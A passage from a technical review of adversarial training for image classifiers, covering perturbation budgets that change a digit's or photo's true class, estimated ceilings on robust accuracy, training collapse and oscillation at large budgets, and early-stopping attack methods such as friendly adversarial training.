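| by hand, every pixel within 0.4 | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the allowed regions around MNIST training images of different classes don't overlap, because the closest pair is 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget. About a fifth of the digits still changed class, so large gaps between images don't guarantee that inherited labels stay correct. A budget of 0.4 can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten a black background to 0.4, which leaves little of the original digit.

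These percentages measure how many digits have a class-changing perturbation within the budget, not how often PGD would choose one, because Tramèr and colleagues designed the changes to alter the class humans see rather than to raise a model's loss. PGD can favour such a change while the model still responds to it. Once the model has learned to keep the old label there, the loss is low and PGD has to search for higher loss elsewhere.

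Tramèr and colleagues then tested trained models on the images. For the automatic images at 0.3 that had changed class, an undefended network's labels matched people's labels on 33%, while those of a network adversarially trained at the same budget matched on none. The samples are small, with 100 automatic images at each budget, but across networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger budgets recognized the changed digit less often. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above.

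One model's designers had proved that for at least 87% of test images, no perturbation up to 0.4 could change its prediction from the correct label. Across all 100 automatically generated images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, the match was 12%. The proof is valid, but for many of these images it guarantees a label that people consider wrong.

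Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by rotating and shifting digits during training as well as perturbing them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why no single budget prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two opposite mistakes a model can make on a perturbed image. Excessive sensitivity means the model changes its answer when the true class hasn't changed, as in the usual adversarial example. Excessive invariance means it keeps its answer when the true class has changed.

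A photograph of a goldfinch illustrates the conflict between resisting noise and detecting a change of class. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in the $\ell_2$ norm, but random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A model that ignores every perturbation of that size must label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a model robust only to smaller perturbations has no guarantee against the noise.

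The general argument starts with the smallest perturbation that gives an image $x$ a different true class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : x+\delta \text{ truly belongs to another class}\}$$

If the training budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that is fully robust around $x$ misclassifies the nearest point of the other class. A budget of at most $\varepsilon^*(x)$ avoids that mistake, but the model may still fail on more distant images that truly share the class of $x$. Such images exist because pixel distance doesn't match meaning. For example, dimming a whole photograph can move it farther in pixel distance than painting out a small object does.

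A distance measure would remove the conflict if it placed every image of the same class as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. An imperfect measure could still make fewer mistakes than pixel distance.

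Ordinary test scores can hide excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simplified dataset in which one feature, $x_1$, is +0.5 or −0.5 and defines the true class. Another feature, $x_2$, is +1 or −1 and is normally almost unrelated to the class. When people collect and clean a dataset, they may remove unusual examples and accidentally make the two features agree about 95% of the time. A model that uses only $x_2$ is then about 95% accurate, and it stays that accurate under any perturbation below 1. But a perturbation just above 0.5 can flip the sign of $x_1$, which changes the true class without changing the model's prediction. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may work like $x_2$, because it helps to identify an 8 in that dataset but doesn't make a digit an 8.

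### The ceiling on robust accuracy

If some attacked images no longer show their original class, a classifier that labels images as people do can't reach 100% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the maximum at about 90%, using two separate methods.

The first uses their human labels. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and add the people's average score on the other 2,629, for a total of 90.46%. This figure is optimistic, since people would probably mislabel at least a few of the images that nobody labelled.

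The second method extrapolates from many training runs. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, leaving $E$. For unlimited synthetic training images of perfect quality, they estimate $E = 0.48$. In their runs, robust accuracy was close to $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, so setting $L = E$ gives a ceiling of 89.8%.

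The two methods agree less closely than they appear to. Another of the paper's fitted formulas gives $E = 0.52$, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of 86.8%. With the image quality of one of the paper's best generators, the ceiling is about 84%. These accuracies are also for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack. All of the estimates extrapolate far beyond any network yet trained.

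A model could score above 90%, because benchmarks count the inherited label as correct even when the image has changed class. The nearest-image classifier of Yang and colleagues could in principle score 100%, and the guaranteed MNIST model matched the original label far more often than it matched people's labels. A CIFAR-10 score well above 90% might therefore mean that a model had become less sensitive than people to real changes. The human figure could also shift, because attacks on a more robust model produce more meaningful changes.

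Current models are far below the ceiling in any case. In April 2026, the network from the 2024 study still had the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71%. A modified version called MeanSparse reached 75.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% under a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on its AutoAttack score, although the range in its charts ends at 64% and doesn't include this model. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models it took from the leaderboard dates from after 2024.

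Wrong labels explain only part of the difference between the network's robust accuracy of 73.71% and 100%. Invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 missing points, and the other 19 come from images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged still recognisable. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy rises to 79.49% for the network and an estimated 96.46% for people, which leaves a gap of 17 points between them. The researchers calculate that closing the gap by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

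Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, also found a gap between robust models and people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These pictures are not perturbed photographs and have no perturbation budget, so the percentages can't be compared with the 90% ceiling. But they suggest that a robust model's prediction is a poor substitute for a human label when counting changed classes.

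### Larger budgets and low-contrast images

Researchers continue to test models at budgets well above 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% that a model would score by always predicting the same class.

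The claims about these larger budgets rest mainly on example pictures, such as Addepalli and colleagues' 2022 image of a frog that partly resembles a deer at 16/255, rather than on a count like the one at 8/255. Whether the class changes also depends on the type of attack. Addepalli and colleagues also show perturbations at 16/255 that are visible but leave the class unchanged, and they found that attacks without access to gradients produce these most reliably. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar contrast in ImageNet, where a patterned perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain but random noise of the same size has no meaning. They also cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

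The same budget affects some images much more than others. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that contrast is an important reason. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an object is brighter than its background, and an attack darkens the object and brightens the background by the full budget. The difference between them then shrinks by twice the budget:

| Original difference, in steps of 1/255 | After 8/255 | After 16/255 | After 32/255 |
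|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (low contrast) | 4 | −12 | −44 |
| 100 (high contrast) | 84 | 68 | 36 |

At 8/255 the low-contrast object has almost disappeared, and at 16/255 it is darker than its background. The high-contrast object is still visible at 32/255. An attack can also use the budget to draw the outlines of something new, which stand out more where the original image is faint.

Addepalli and colleagues show pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN that fit this explanation. They made each perturbation at the largest budget, then reduced it to fit the smaller ones, so that the same image could be compared across budgets. The low-contrast images changed class at budgets where the high-contrast images did not. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't ask a panel of people to label the pictures.

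They also compared their training method, which aims for robustness only to changes that preserve the class, with an earlier one. Their method's advantage in robust accuracy grew with image contrast. We would expect this if large perturbations preserve the class more often in high-contrast images, but the evidence is indirect, since contrast could affect the two methods differently for other reasons.

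Budgets also need to differ between datasets. For SVHN, Addepalli and colleagues put the limit for imperceptible perturbations at 4/255, while Yang and colleagues list 8/255 as the usual budget. The closest SVHN training images with different labels are 24/255 apart, so their allowed regions overlap at budgets above 12/255. The corresponding limit for CIFAR-10 is more than twice as high.

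## Why large perturbation budgets make training oscillate or collapse

The earlier example of two training points, at +1 and −1, is enough to produce both problems. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, gives an input $x$ the score $wx$, and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Any positive $w$ classifies both points correctly, and any negative $w$ gets both wrong. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the highest loss an attack can reach is the same for both points:

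$$L_\epsilon(w)=\log\big(1+e^{-w+\epsilon|w|}\big)$$

With ε = 0.5, the exponent is $-0.5w$ for positive weights. The loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so training ends with a positive weight and 100% clean and robust accuracy. With ε = 1.5, the exponent is $0.5w$ for positive weights and $2.5|w|$ for negative ones, so the loss rises in both directions from zero and is lowest at $w=0$.

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 doesn't settle there. Starting from $w=0.1$, it goes as follows:

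| Update | $w$ | Clean accuracy | Positive point after the attack | Its inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100% | −0.5 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.074 | 100% | −0.5 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.049 | 100% | −0.5 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.024 | 100% | −0.5 | wrong |
| 4 | −0.002 | 0% | 2.5 | right |
| 5 | 0.124 | 100% | −0.5 | wrong |

The weight then falls again, and the cycle repeats every five or six updates. Clean accuracy alternates between 100% and 0%, while robust accuracy stays at 0%.

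While $w$ is positive, the attack moves each point across the true boundary, and the wrong labels lower $w$ by about 0.025 per update. Once $w$ is negative, the attack reverses direction and moves the positive point to 2.5, further into its own class, instead of to −0.5. The label is now correct, and the correction is about five times as large because 2.5 is five times as far from zero as −0.5.

A learning rate that decays toward zero stops the oscillation, but the model still can't tell the classes apart. The swings shrink around $w=0$, where the model gives every input a 50% chance of being positive.

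In this example, wrong labels, overlapping allowed regions and a best weight of zero all appear as ε passes 1. The overlap, rather than the wrong labels, makes the task impossible. In the earlier variant with the negative point at −3, a model that can also shift its boundary could train successfully at ε = 1.5 despite the wrong label.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) studies how large a budget can be before even the best possible classifier does no better than one that always gives the same answer. For two normally distributed classes with equal spread, the limit in the $\ell_2$ norm is half the distance between their centres. For the earlier Gaussian example, the paper's formula gives a lowest possible robust error of 2% with no attack, 16% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1.

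### Budgets larger than the margin

Training can also go wrong because the budget is large compared with the margin, the distance from an input to the model's boundary, wherever the true boundary is. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove a theorem about the margin. Their loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, so it is zero exactly at the model's boundary.

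Let $\rho^*$ be the highest loss within the budget ε around one correctly classified input, and suppose an update lowers that maximum. An attack must now go further than ε to reach a loss of $\rho^*$. What this implies for the margin depends on the budget:

- If ε equals the margin, $\rho^*$ is zero and the distance needed to reach it is the margin itself. The update therefore increases the margin.
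- If ε is smaller than the margin, $\rho^*$ is negative, and an attack reaches it before the boundary. The distance is a lower bound on the margin, so the new margin is still larger than ε.
- If ε is larger than the margin, $\rho^*$ is positive, and an attack reaches it only beyond the boundary. The distance is an upper bound on the margin, which may shrink even as the bound rises.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the margin is 3, both in steps of 1/255, and the loss rises in a straight line with the distance δ from the input. Two possible updates have these effects:

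| | Loss at distance δ | Loss at the budget | Distance where the loss reaches 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | δ − 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| First update | δ − 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Second update | 0.4δ − 0.8 | 2.4 | 14.5 | 2 |

The second update lowers the training loss more than the first, but it leaves the input closer to the boundary than before.

The theorem applies to one input at a time and assumes that the attack finds the true maximum. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues obtain an approximate version of the lower-bound guarantee that requires the budget to be no larger than a somewhat stricter measure of the margin.

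They also tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during PGD training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5. Most margins were near zero at the start. Training mainly helped the images that were already easy. By the end, some margins exceeded 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05.

This theorem doesn't give a budget at which training must fail. If margins start near zero, almost any fixed budget is too large at first, including 8/255, yet training at 8/255 works. The theorem shows only that a guarantee is missing, and we need experiments to find out when that matters.

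### The collapse on CIFAR-10

Three papers report clean accuracy after PGD training at different budgets. The most recent, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), is about altering images so that models can't learn from them, but it includes results from training on unaltered data for comparison.

| Training budget | Ding and colleagues | Addepalli and colleagues | *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* |
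|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | – | – | 88.31% |
| 4/255 | – | – | 86.41% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 81.12% | 80.59% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 64.93% | 60.15% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% | – | – |

Clean accuracy falls by 16 to 20 points when the training budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255. At 24/255 it falls almost to the 10% expected from always predicting the same class. The network trained at 24/255 has apparently learned almost nothing from the images, since attacks barely change its accuracy, which stays between 8.68% and 10.60% at every attack budget from 4/255 to 32/255.

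Training with a larger budget can also make a model less robust to large attacks. Addepalli and colleagues tested this with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that learns the labels from clean images and separately penalises differences between predictions on the clean and perturbed versions. Under a strong gradient-based attack at 16/255, the TRADES network trained at 8/255 had 19.27% robust accuracy, while the one trained at 16/255 had only 10.10%. With ordinary PGD training, the larger budget raised robust accuracy from 15.77% to 26.73%.

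### Raising the budget gradually

To test whether training with a budget of 24/255 fails regardless of how the budget is reached, Ding and colleagues raised it linearly from zero to that value over the first 50 epochs. They reasoned that a small early budget is less likely to exceed the margins.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
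| 16/255 throughout | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| raised to 16/255 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| 24/255 throughout | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| raised to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

The gradual schedule prevented the collapse, raising clean accuracy at 24/255 from 10.90% to 58.36%. Both runs used the same images, rule for copying labels and final budget, so neither the final budget nor the copied labels can be the whole cause of the collapse.

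The collapse at 24/255 looks mainly like an optimisation failure. The failed run probably had fewer wrong labels than the successful one, because attacks are most likely to change what an image shows when the network is robust. The labels also don't contradict one another directly, because the budget is below 27/255, the point at which the allowed regions around differently labelled images start to overlap, according to measurements by Yang and colleagues.

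A poor start to training doesn't explain the steadier decline in accuracy at smaller budgets. At 16/255, the gradual schedule added less than two points of clean accuracy, leaving the network about 15 points below the one trained at 8/255. The remaining possible causes are wrong labels, the switch away from weak features, and the mixing of different classes inside the network.

The rescue at 24/255 is also incomplete. Against attacks of that size, the rescued network's robust accuracy is 9.66%, no better than the collapsed network's 9.69%. The rescued network does better on clean inputs and against smaller attacks.

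Shaeiri and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point. They first tried to train from random weights at large budgets, and the training loss hardly fell. On MNIST this happened above a budget of about 0.35. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the attack's settings made little difference. They then started from a network already trained at a smaller budget and continued for just five epochs at the larger one. On CIFAR-10, they compared the results with a published network trained at 8/255, using a 200-step PGD attack:

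| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Starting from an ordinary network didn't help, so the benefit came from earlier robust training and not just from having learned the classes. To investigate why, the loss was measured along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. From random weights, the loss fell smoothly to the solution when the budget was small, but not when it was large. From robust weights, the loss curve was close to a simple bowl even at the large budget. These measurements cover only one line through millions of dimensions, but they fit the finding that good weights exist and are hard to reach from a random start.

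They also tried raising the budget a little every epoch. This worked on MNIST, where adding 0.01 per epoch up to 0.4 gave 91% robust accuracy at that budget. On CIFAR-10, every schedule they tried led to either poor robust accuracy or overfitting. Ding and colleagues had more success with a gradual schedule on the same dataset, so the details of the schedule or training setup seem to matter.

High robust accuracy at a very large budget can be misleading. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attack turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network that had 80% robust accuracy at 0.5 under the attack used in training. When the attack took more, smaller steps, robust accuracy fell to 30%, and an attack that used the gradient itself instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network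 had made the attack's gradients less useful without becoming robust, a problem known as gradient masking. Their network for a budget of 0.4 remained robust under the same attacks.

### How a large budget changes the loss surface

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies how the loss depends on a model's weights and why large budgets make it harder to minimise by gradient descent. Its simplest example is a one-weight logistic model like the one above, but with a single training input. The adversarial loss has a kink at $w=0$, where the best attack switches direction. At ε = 0.6 the slope changes size at the kink but keeps its sign, so gradient descent can pass through. At ε = 1.2 the slope changes sign, and the kink becomes the minimum.

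For more general models they assume that the ordinary loss is smooth and prove that

$$\lVert\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\rVert\;\le\;L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Here $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it changes with the input. When two sets of weights are almost identical, the first term vanishes but the second doesn't, because a tiny change in the weights can move the best attack by up to 2ε, from one side of the allowed region to the other. In the two-point example, this moves the attacked point from 2.5 to −0.5, and the slope jumps from −1.25 to 0.25.

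They also prove that for a linear classifier, a large enough budget makes zero the best value for all the weights. For example, if the budget lets an attack turn an input into all zeros, a linear model without a constant term gives every class the same score on that input. With $K$ classes, the loss is then at least $\log K$ whatever the weights are, and setting all the weights to zero achieves $\log K$. For most images, this argument requires a budget far above 24/255, and the theorem doesn't apply to deep networks. But deep networks usually start training with small weights, so they could get stuck in a similar way.

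In experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, larger budgets produced smaller gradients during the first 2,000 updates, and the weights stayed close to their starting values. In some other runs, the network never left this small-gradient region and ended up giving the same output for every image. This can happen when every unit in a layer outputs zero for all training images. No gradient then reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it receive no information about the image. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues saw this collapse mostly in narrow networks with large budgets.

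Late in training the pattern reversed. Gradients nearly vanished in ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, and larger budgets produced larger gradients. The weights were still fluctuating when training ended. The team also proved an upper limit on how often large gradients occur, which loosens as the budget grows. The measurements are stronger evidence, because an upper limit can't show that large gradients actually occur.

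Another experiment tested whether abrupt changes in the attack were responsible. The researchers shifted a trained network's weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found for the two versions. The perturbations were almost the same when the shift was along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction where the loss curved most. Robust error also rose sharply in that direction. We would expect this if the loss surface is steep where the best perturbation changes quickly.

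In this analysis, large budgets destabilise training through their effect on optimisation, which would arise even if every inherited label were correct. The analysis does not refer to the true boundary.

Their remedy was again to start with a small budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, robust accuracy under PGD was 91.4% with a constant budget and 93.3% with one that increased linearly. Training with the constant budget didn't collapse here, although it did in the experiments by Shaeiri and colleagues, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the budget at which training collapses. The increasing budget also worked across a wider range of learning rates, while gradually raising the learning rate didn't help in a similar way. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gain was smaller, from 45.0% to 46.5%.

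Later methods also take the precaution of starting with a smaller budget. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), which gives some images larger budgets than others, uses half the budget in the first epochs. Addepalli and colleagues hold the budget at a quarter of its maximum for the first quarter of training and then raise it steadily until the last epoch.

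### Oscillation at ordinary budgets

Robust accuracy can also oscillate at 8/255, where training does not usually collapse completely. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) notes that each update depends on the perturbation as well as on the data and the current weights, and links this to adversarial training's greater sensitivity to settings such as the learning-rate schedule. Three recent studies attribute instability mostly to the optimiser or the loss function, not to wrong labels.

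In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that training oscillates because the optimiser moves the model's decision boundary too quickly. They trained a small network to separate two noisy concentric circles with radii of 0.35 and 1. The perturbation budget was 0.1 per coordinate, too small to move a typical point halfway to the other circle, though the noise put some points closer. Robust accuracy still oscillated, with a sudden drop at epoch 27 when the boundary shifted a long way in a single epoch. They argue that simply lowering the learning rate would slow training and lead to overfitting later.

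Their method instead averages the weights after each epoch:

$$\theta'_t=\lambda\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t+1}{t+10}$$

Here $\theta'_{t-1}$ is the previous average, and $\theta_t$ is the result of training from it for epoch $t$. The model keeps 82% of the change that training makes in the first epoch, but only 7% of the change in epoch 120.

For a large CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at 8/255, averaging raised robust accuracy from 48.77% to 52.80% under 20-step PGD, but only from 47.78% to 48.35% under AutoAttack. With TRADES, averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy more, from 50.38% to 53.73%. On ResNet-18, averaging together with an extra loss term reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy late in training from 4.97 points to 0.83, so the method also limits robust overfitting.

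Averaging can damp the oscillations without correcting any labels. In the two-point example, if each epoch is a single update, averaging is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $9/(t+10)$. The weight then converges to zero, as it does with any suitable decaying rate.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, examined a less visible kind of instability. In some TRADES runs, robust accuracy looked unusually high under ten-step PGD but was low under AutoAttack. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, seven of ten runs with identical settings and different random seeds were unstable. Average results for that configuration were:

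| Type of run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| unstable | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| unstable seeds with their fix | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

One proposed cause of the instability is the loss term that rewards the model for making similar predictions on clean and perturbed images. A model can reduce this term by becoming robust, or by making its loss surface so jagged that PGD can't find a damaging perturbation. When one run became unstable, the gradient of this term spiked, while the gradient of the term used to fit the labels stayed fairly steady.

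Smaller batches, higher learning rates and a lower weight on the robustness term all made this instability more common. At the lowest weight, all ten runs failed at every batch size and learning rate tested. Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large update. The fix imitates this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever a check suggests that PGD is failing to find high losses. Every run used a budget of 8/255, so the instability doesn't require a large budget, but the study didn't test whether a larger one would make it worse.

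*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that training can oscillate without wrong labels. It analyses gradient descent on a linear logistic model, using data for which some linear classifier gives each input its original label under every allowed perturbation. In ordinary training on separable data with a fixed learning rate, the loss may jump around at first but eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice prove that in adversarial training the loss can keep rising from time to time, however long training runs and whatever the learning rate.

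The proof uses a single training example with one strong feature of size 2 and a huge number of weak features. The budget $c$ is below 2 but larger than each weak feature, so the attack can reverse every weak feature but not the strong one. If the strong feature defines the class, the label that the perturbed example inherits is always right.

Each weak feature's weight behaves like $w$ in the two-point example. Its best value is zero, but the loss has a kink there, and steps of fixed size keep overshooting it. One such weight does little harm, but together they can outweigh the progress on the strong feature. Zero is the correct value for these weights because a robust classifier should ignore features that the attack can reverse. In the two-point example, however, the attack reverses the only feature that defines the class, so the same mechanism destroys the classifier.

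Feng and Paudice therefore blame the combination of fixed steps and a loss with kinks. The budget matters because it creates the kinks, but the result holds for any $c$ between 0 and 2, not just large values. The example is extreme, because keeping the loss high after $T$ updates requires $16T^4$ weak features, or 1.6 billion for 100 updates. Feng and Paudice also prove that on any fixed dataset of this separable kind, the loss still approaches zero in the long run, so repeated rises don't mean training has collapsed.

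## Stopping the attack once the model's prediction changes

A loss-based attack keeps perturbing the image after the model misclassifies it. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed stopping the attack at about the moment the prediction changes, a method called friendly adversarial training (FAT). The perturbed image still keeps the original image's label, and the budget still limits the perturbation.

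### Cross-over mixture

They argue that PGD pushes some inputs so far across the model's boundary that those inputs land among inputs of the other class. Training then has to separate two groups the attack has mixed, a problem they call cross-over mixture. In their example with two classes of points in a plane, the mixture appears from about the sixth of ten PGD steps.

Perturbed CIFAR-10 images of different classes can't coincide at 8/255, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the classes mix in a network's internal outputs. They trained an eight-layer network on two classes, birds and deer, starting with unaltered images before introducing perturbed ones. They plotted the seventh layer's output in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Unaltered birds and deer formed separate groups. The groups were heavily mixed after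 20-step PGD at 8/255, but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped once the prediction changed. Plots of a much larger network, with deer, horses and trucks, looked similar.

The plots are weaker evidence than they seem. Only one layer follows the seventh, so a successful attack has to move an image towards another class there, and an attack that stops at the boundary will cause less mixing. The plots also don't show what the images look like. Attacks on networks trained on unaltered images usually don't change the visible class, so a perturbed bird may still look like a bird even if its seventh-layer representation lies among those of deer. Cross-over mixture can therefore occur even when every inherited label is correct.

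### The least harmful misclassified input

Instead of the allowed input with the highest loss, FAT looks for the one with the lowest loss among those that the model misclassifies by a margin $\rho$:

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'\in x+S}\ell(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f(x'),y)-\min_{k}\ell(f(x'),k)\ge\rho$$

With cross-entropy, the left side of the constraint is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted class's probability to the inherited label's. A margin of 0.1 means the model assigns the wrong class at least 1.1 times the probability of the inherited label. If no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification, FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as before.

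Zhang and colleagues approximate this search with an algorithm named PGD-K-τ, where $K$ is the maximum number of steps and τ the number of extra steps after the prediction changes:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Check the model's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is zero, stop and return the current image.
3. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, lower τ by one.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step of size $\alpha$ and project the result back into the allowed region.
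5. Lower $K$ by one. If $K$ is now zero, return the current image. Otherwise go back to line 2.

In the two-point example, suppose the weight is positive, the budget is 1.5, and the attack takes up to ten steps of 0.15. The positive point starts at 1:

| Steps taken | Position | Prediction | τ = 0 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | positive | step | step |
| 6 | 0.10 | positive | step | step |
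| 7 | −0.05 | negative | stop | lower τ to 0, step |
| 8 | −0.20 | negative | – | stop |

Ordinary PGD, which is the same algorithm with τ = $K$, continues to −0.50.

The true boundary is at 0, so the inherited label "positive" is wrong at all three end points. But a point at −0.05 lowers the weight only about a tenth as much as one at −0.50. Early stopping therefore makes the oscillation smaller and less frequent but doesn't end it. With τ = 0 and the same learning rate as before, clean accuracy drops to 0% about once every 21 updates instead of every five or six.

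When the weight turns negative, the model misclassifies the original point, so the algorithm stops at its first check and the model trains on the unaltered input.

Zhang and colleagues treat $\tau\alpha$ as an approximation of $\rho$. The approximation is loose, because $\alpha$ is a distance in pixel values and $\rho$ is a difference in loss. In tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ grew, while robust accuracy levelled off at about $\tau = 2$. They recommend starting $\tau$ at 0 and raising it during training to at most 3.

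### The bound on robust risk

A theorem in the same paper concerns the robust risk, the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the prediction differ from the original label:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le \mathbb E\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathbb E\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y)$$

The first term is the loss on unaltered inputs. In the second, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss among misclassified points plus $\rho$ if the model misclassifies $X'$, and the highest loss otherwise. The theorem assumes that the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input. (Cross-entropy needs rescaling to satisfy this, since it can be as low as 0.69 there.)

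The argument depends mostly on that assumption. If an attack can fool the model, every misclassified point contributes at least 1 to the bound, so the one with the lowest loss is enough for the bound to hold, and it gives a tighter bound than the point with the highest loss. But a tighter bound doesn't prove that training on these points makes a model more robust, or that PGD-K-τ finds them. The risk also uses the original input's label, even where the perturbation has changed the true class.

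### Larger budgets and Wide ResNets

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested them mainly at 8/255. With ordinary training, robust accuracy fell sharply at budgets above about 0.06 (15/255). FAT kept working at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 its robust accuracy also declined above 0.09. On SVHN, robust accuracy under ordinary training fell sharply above about 0.03.

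The breakdown point on CIFAR-10 depends on more than the dataset. A network that Addepalli and colleagues trained with PGD at 16/255 lost clean accuracy but still had 46.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

In FAT's results, both methods did badly at budgets above about 0.075 against a version of PGD that maximises a score difference instead of cross-entropy. As the budget grew, robust accuracy under ordinary PGD rose while accuracy under this attack fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. Whatever the cause, the ordinary PGD figures overstate how robust those networks are.

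For their main comparison, they trained larger networks called Wide ResNets and tested them all at about 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Score-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

They conclude from this that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. The FAT network trained at 16/255 nearly matches the ordinary adversarially trained network on clean images and beats it under attack. However, the ordinary network's figures come from an earlier paper, and there is no ordinary network trained at 16/255, so the effect of early stopping can't be separated from that of the larger budget. All three networks also have clean accuracy well below the figure of about 95% for training without attacks.

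Combining FAT with TRADES had a smaller effect. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.61% to 55.98%. With a bound of 16/255, clean accuracy was 84.39% and accuracy under PGD was 57.12%.

### Stopping at a confidence threshold

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *SAT*, developed a similar method independently. They first named it ATES, for adversarial training with early stopping, and later P-SAT. Instead of counting steps, it measures how confidently the model is wrong, using the gap

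$$\psi(x)=\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x)-p_y(x)$$

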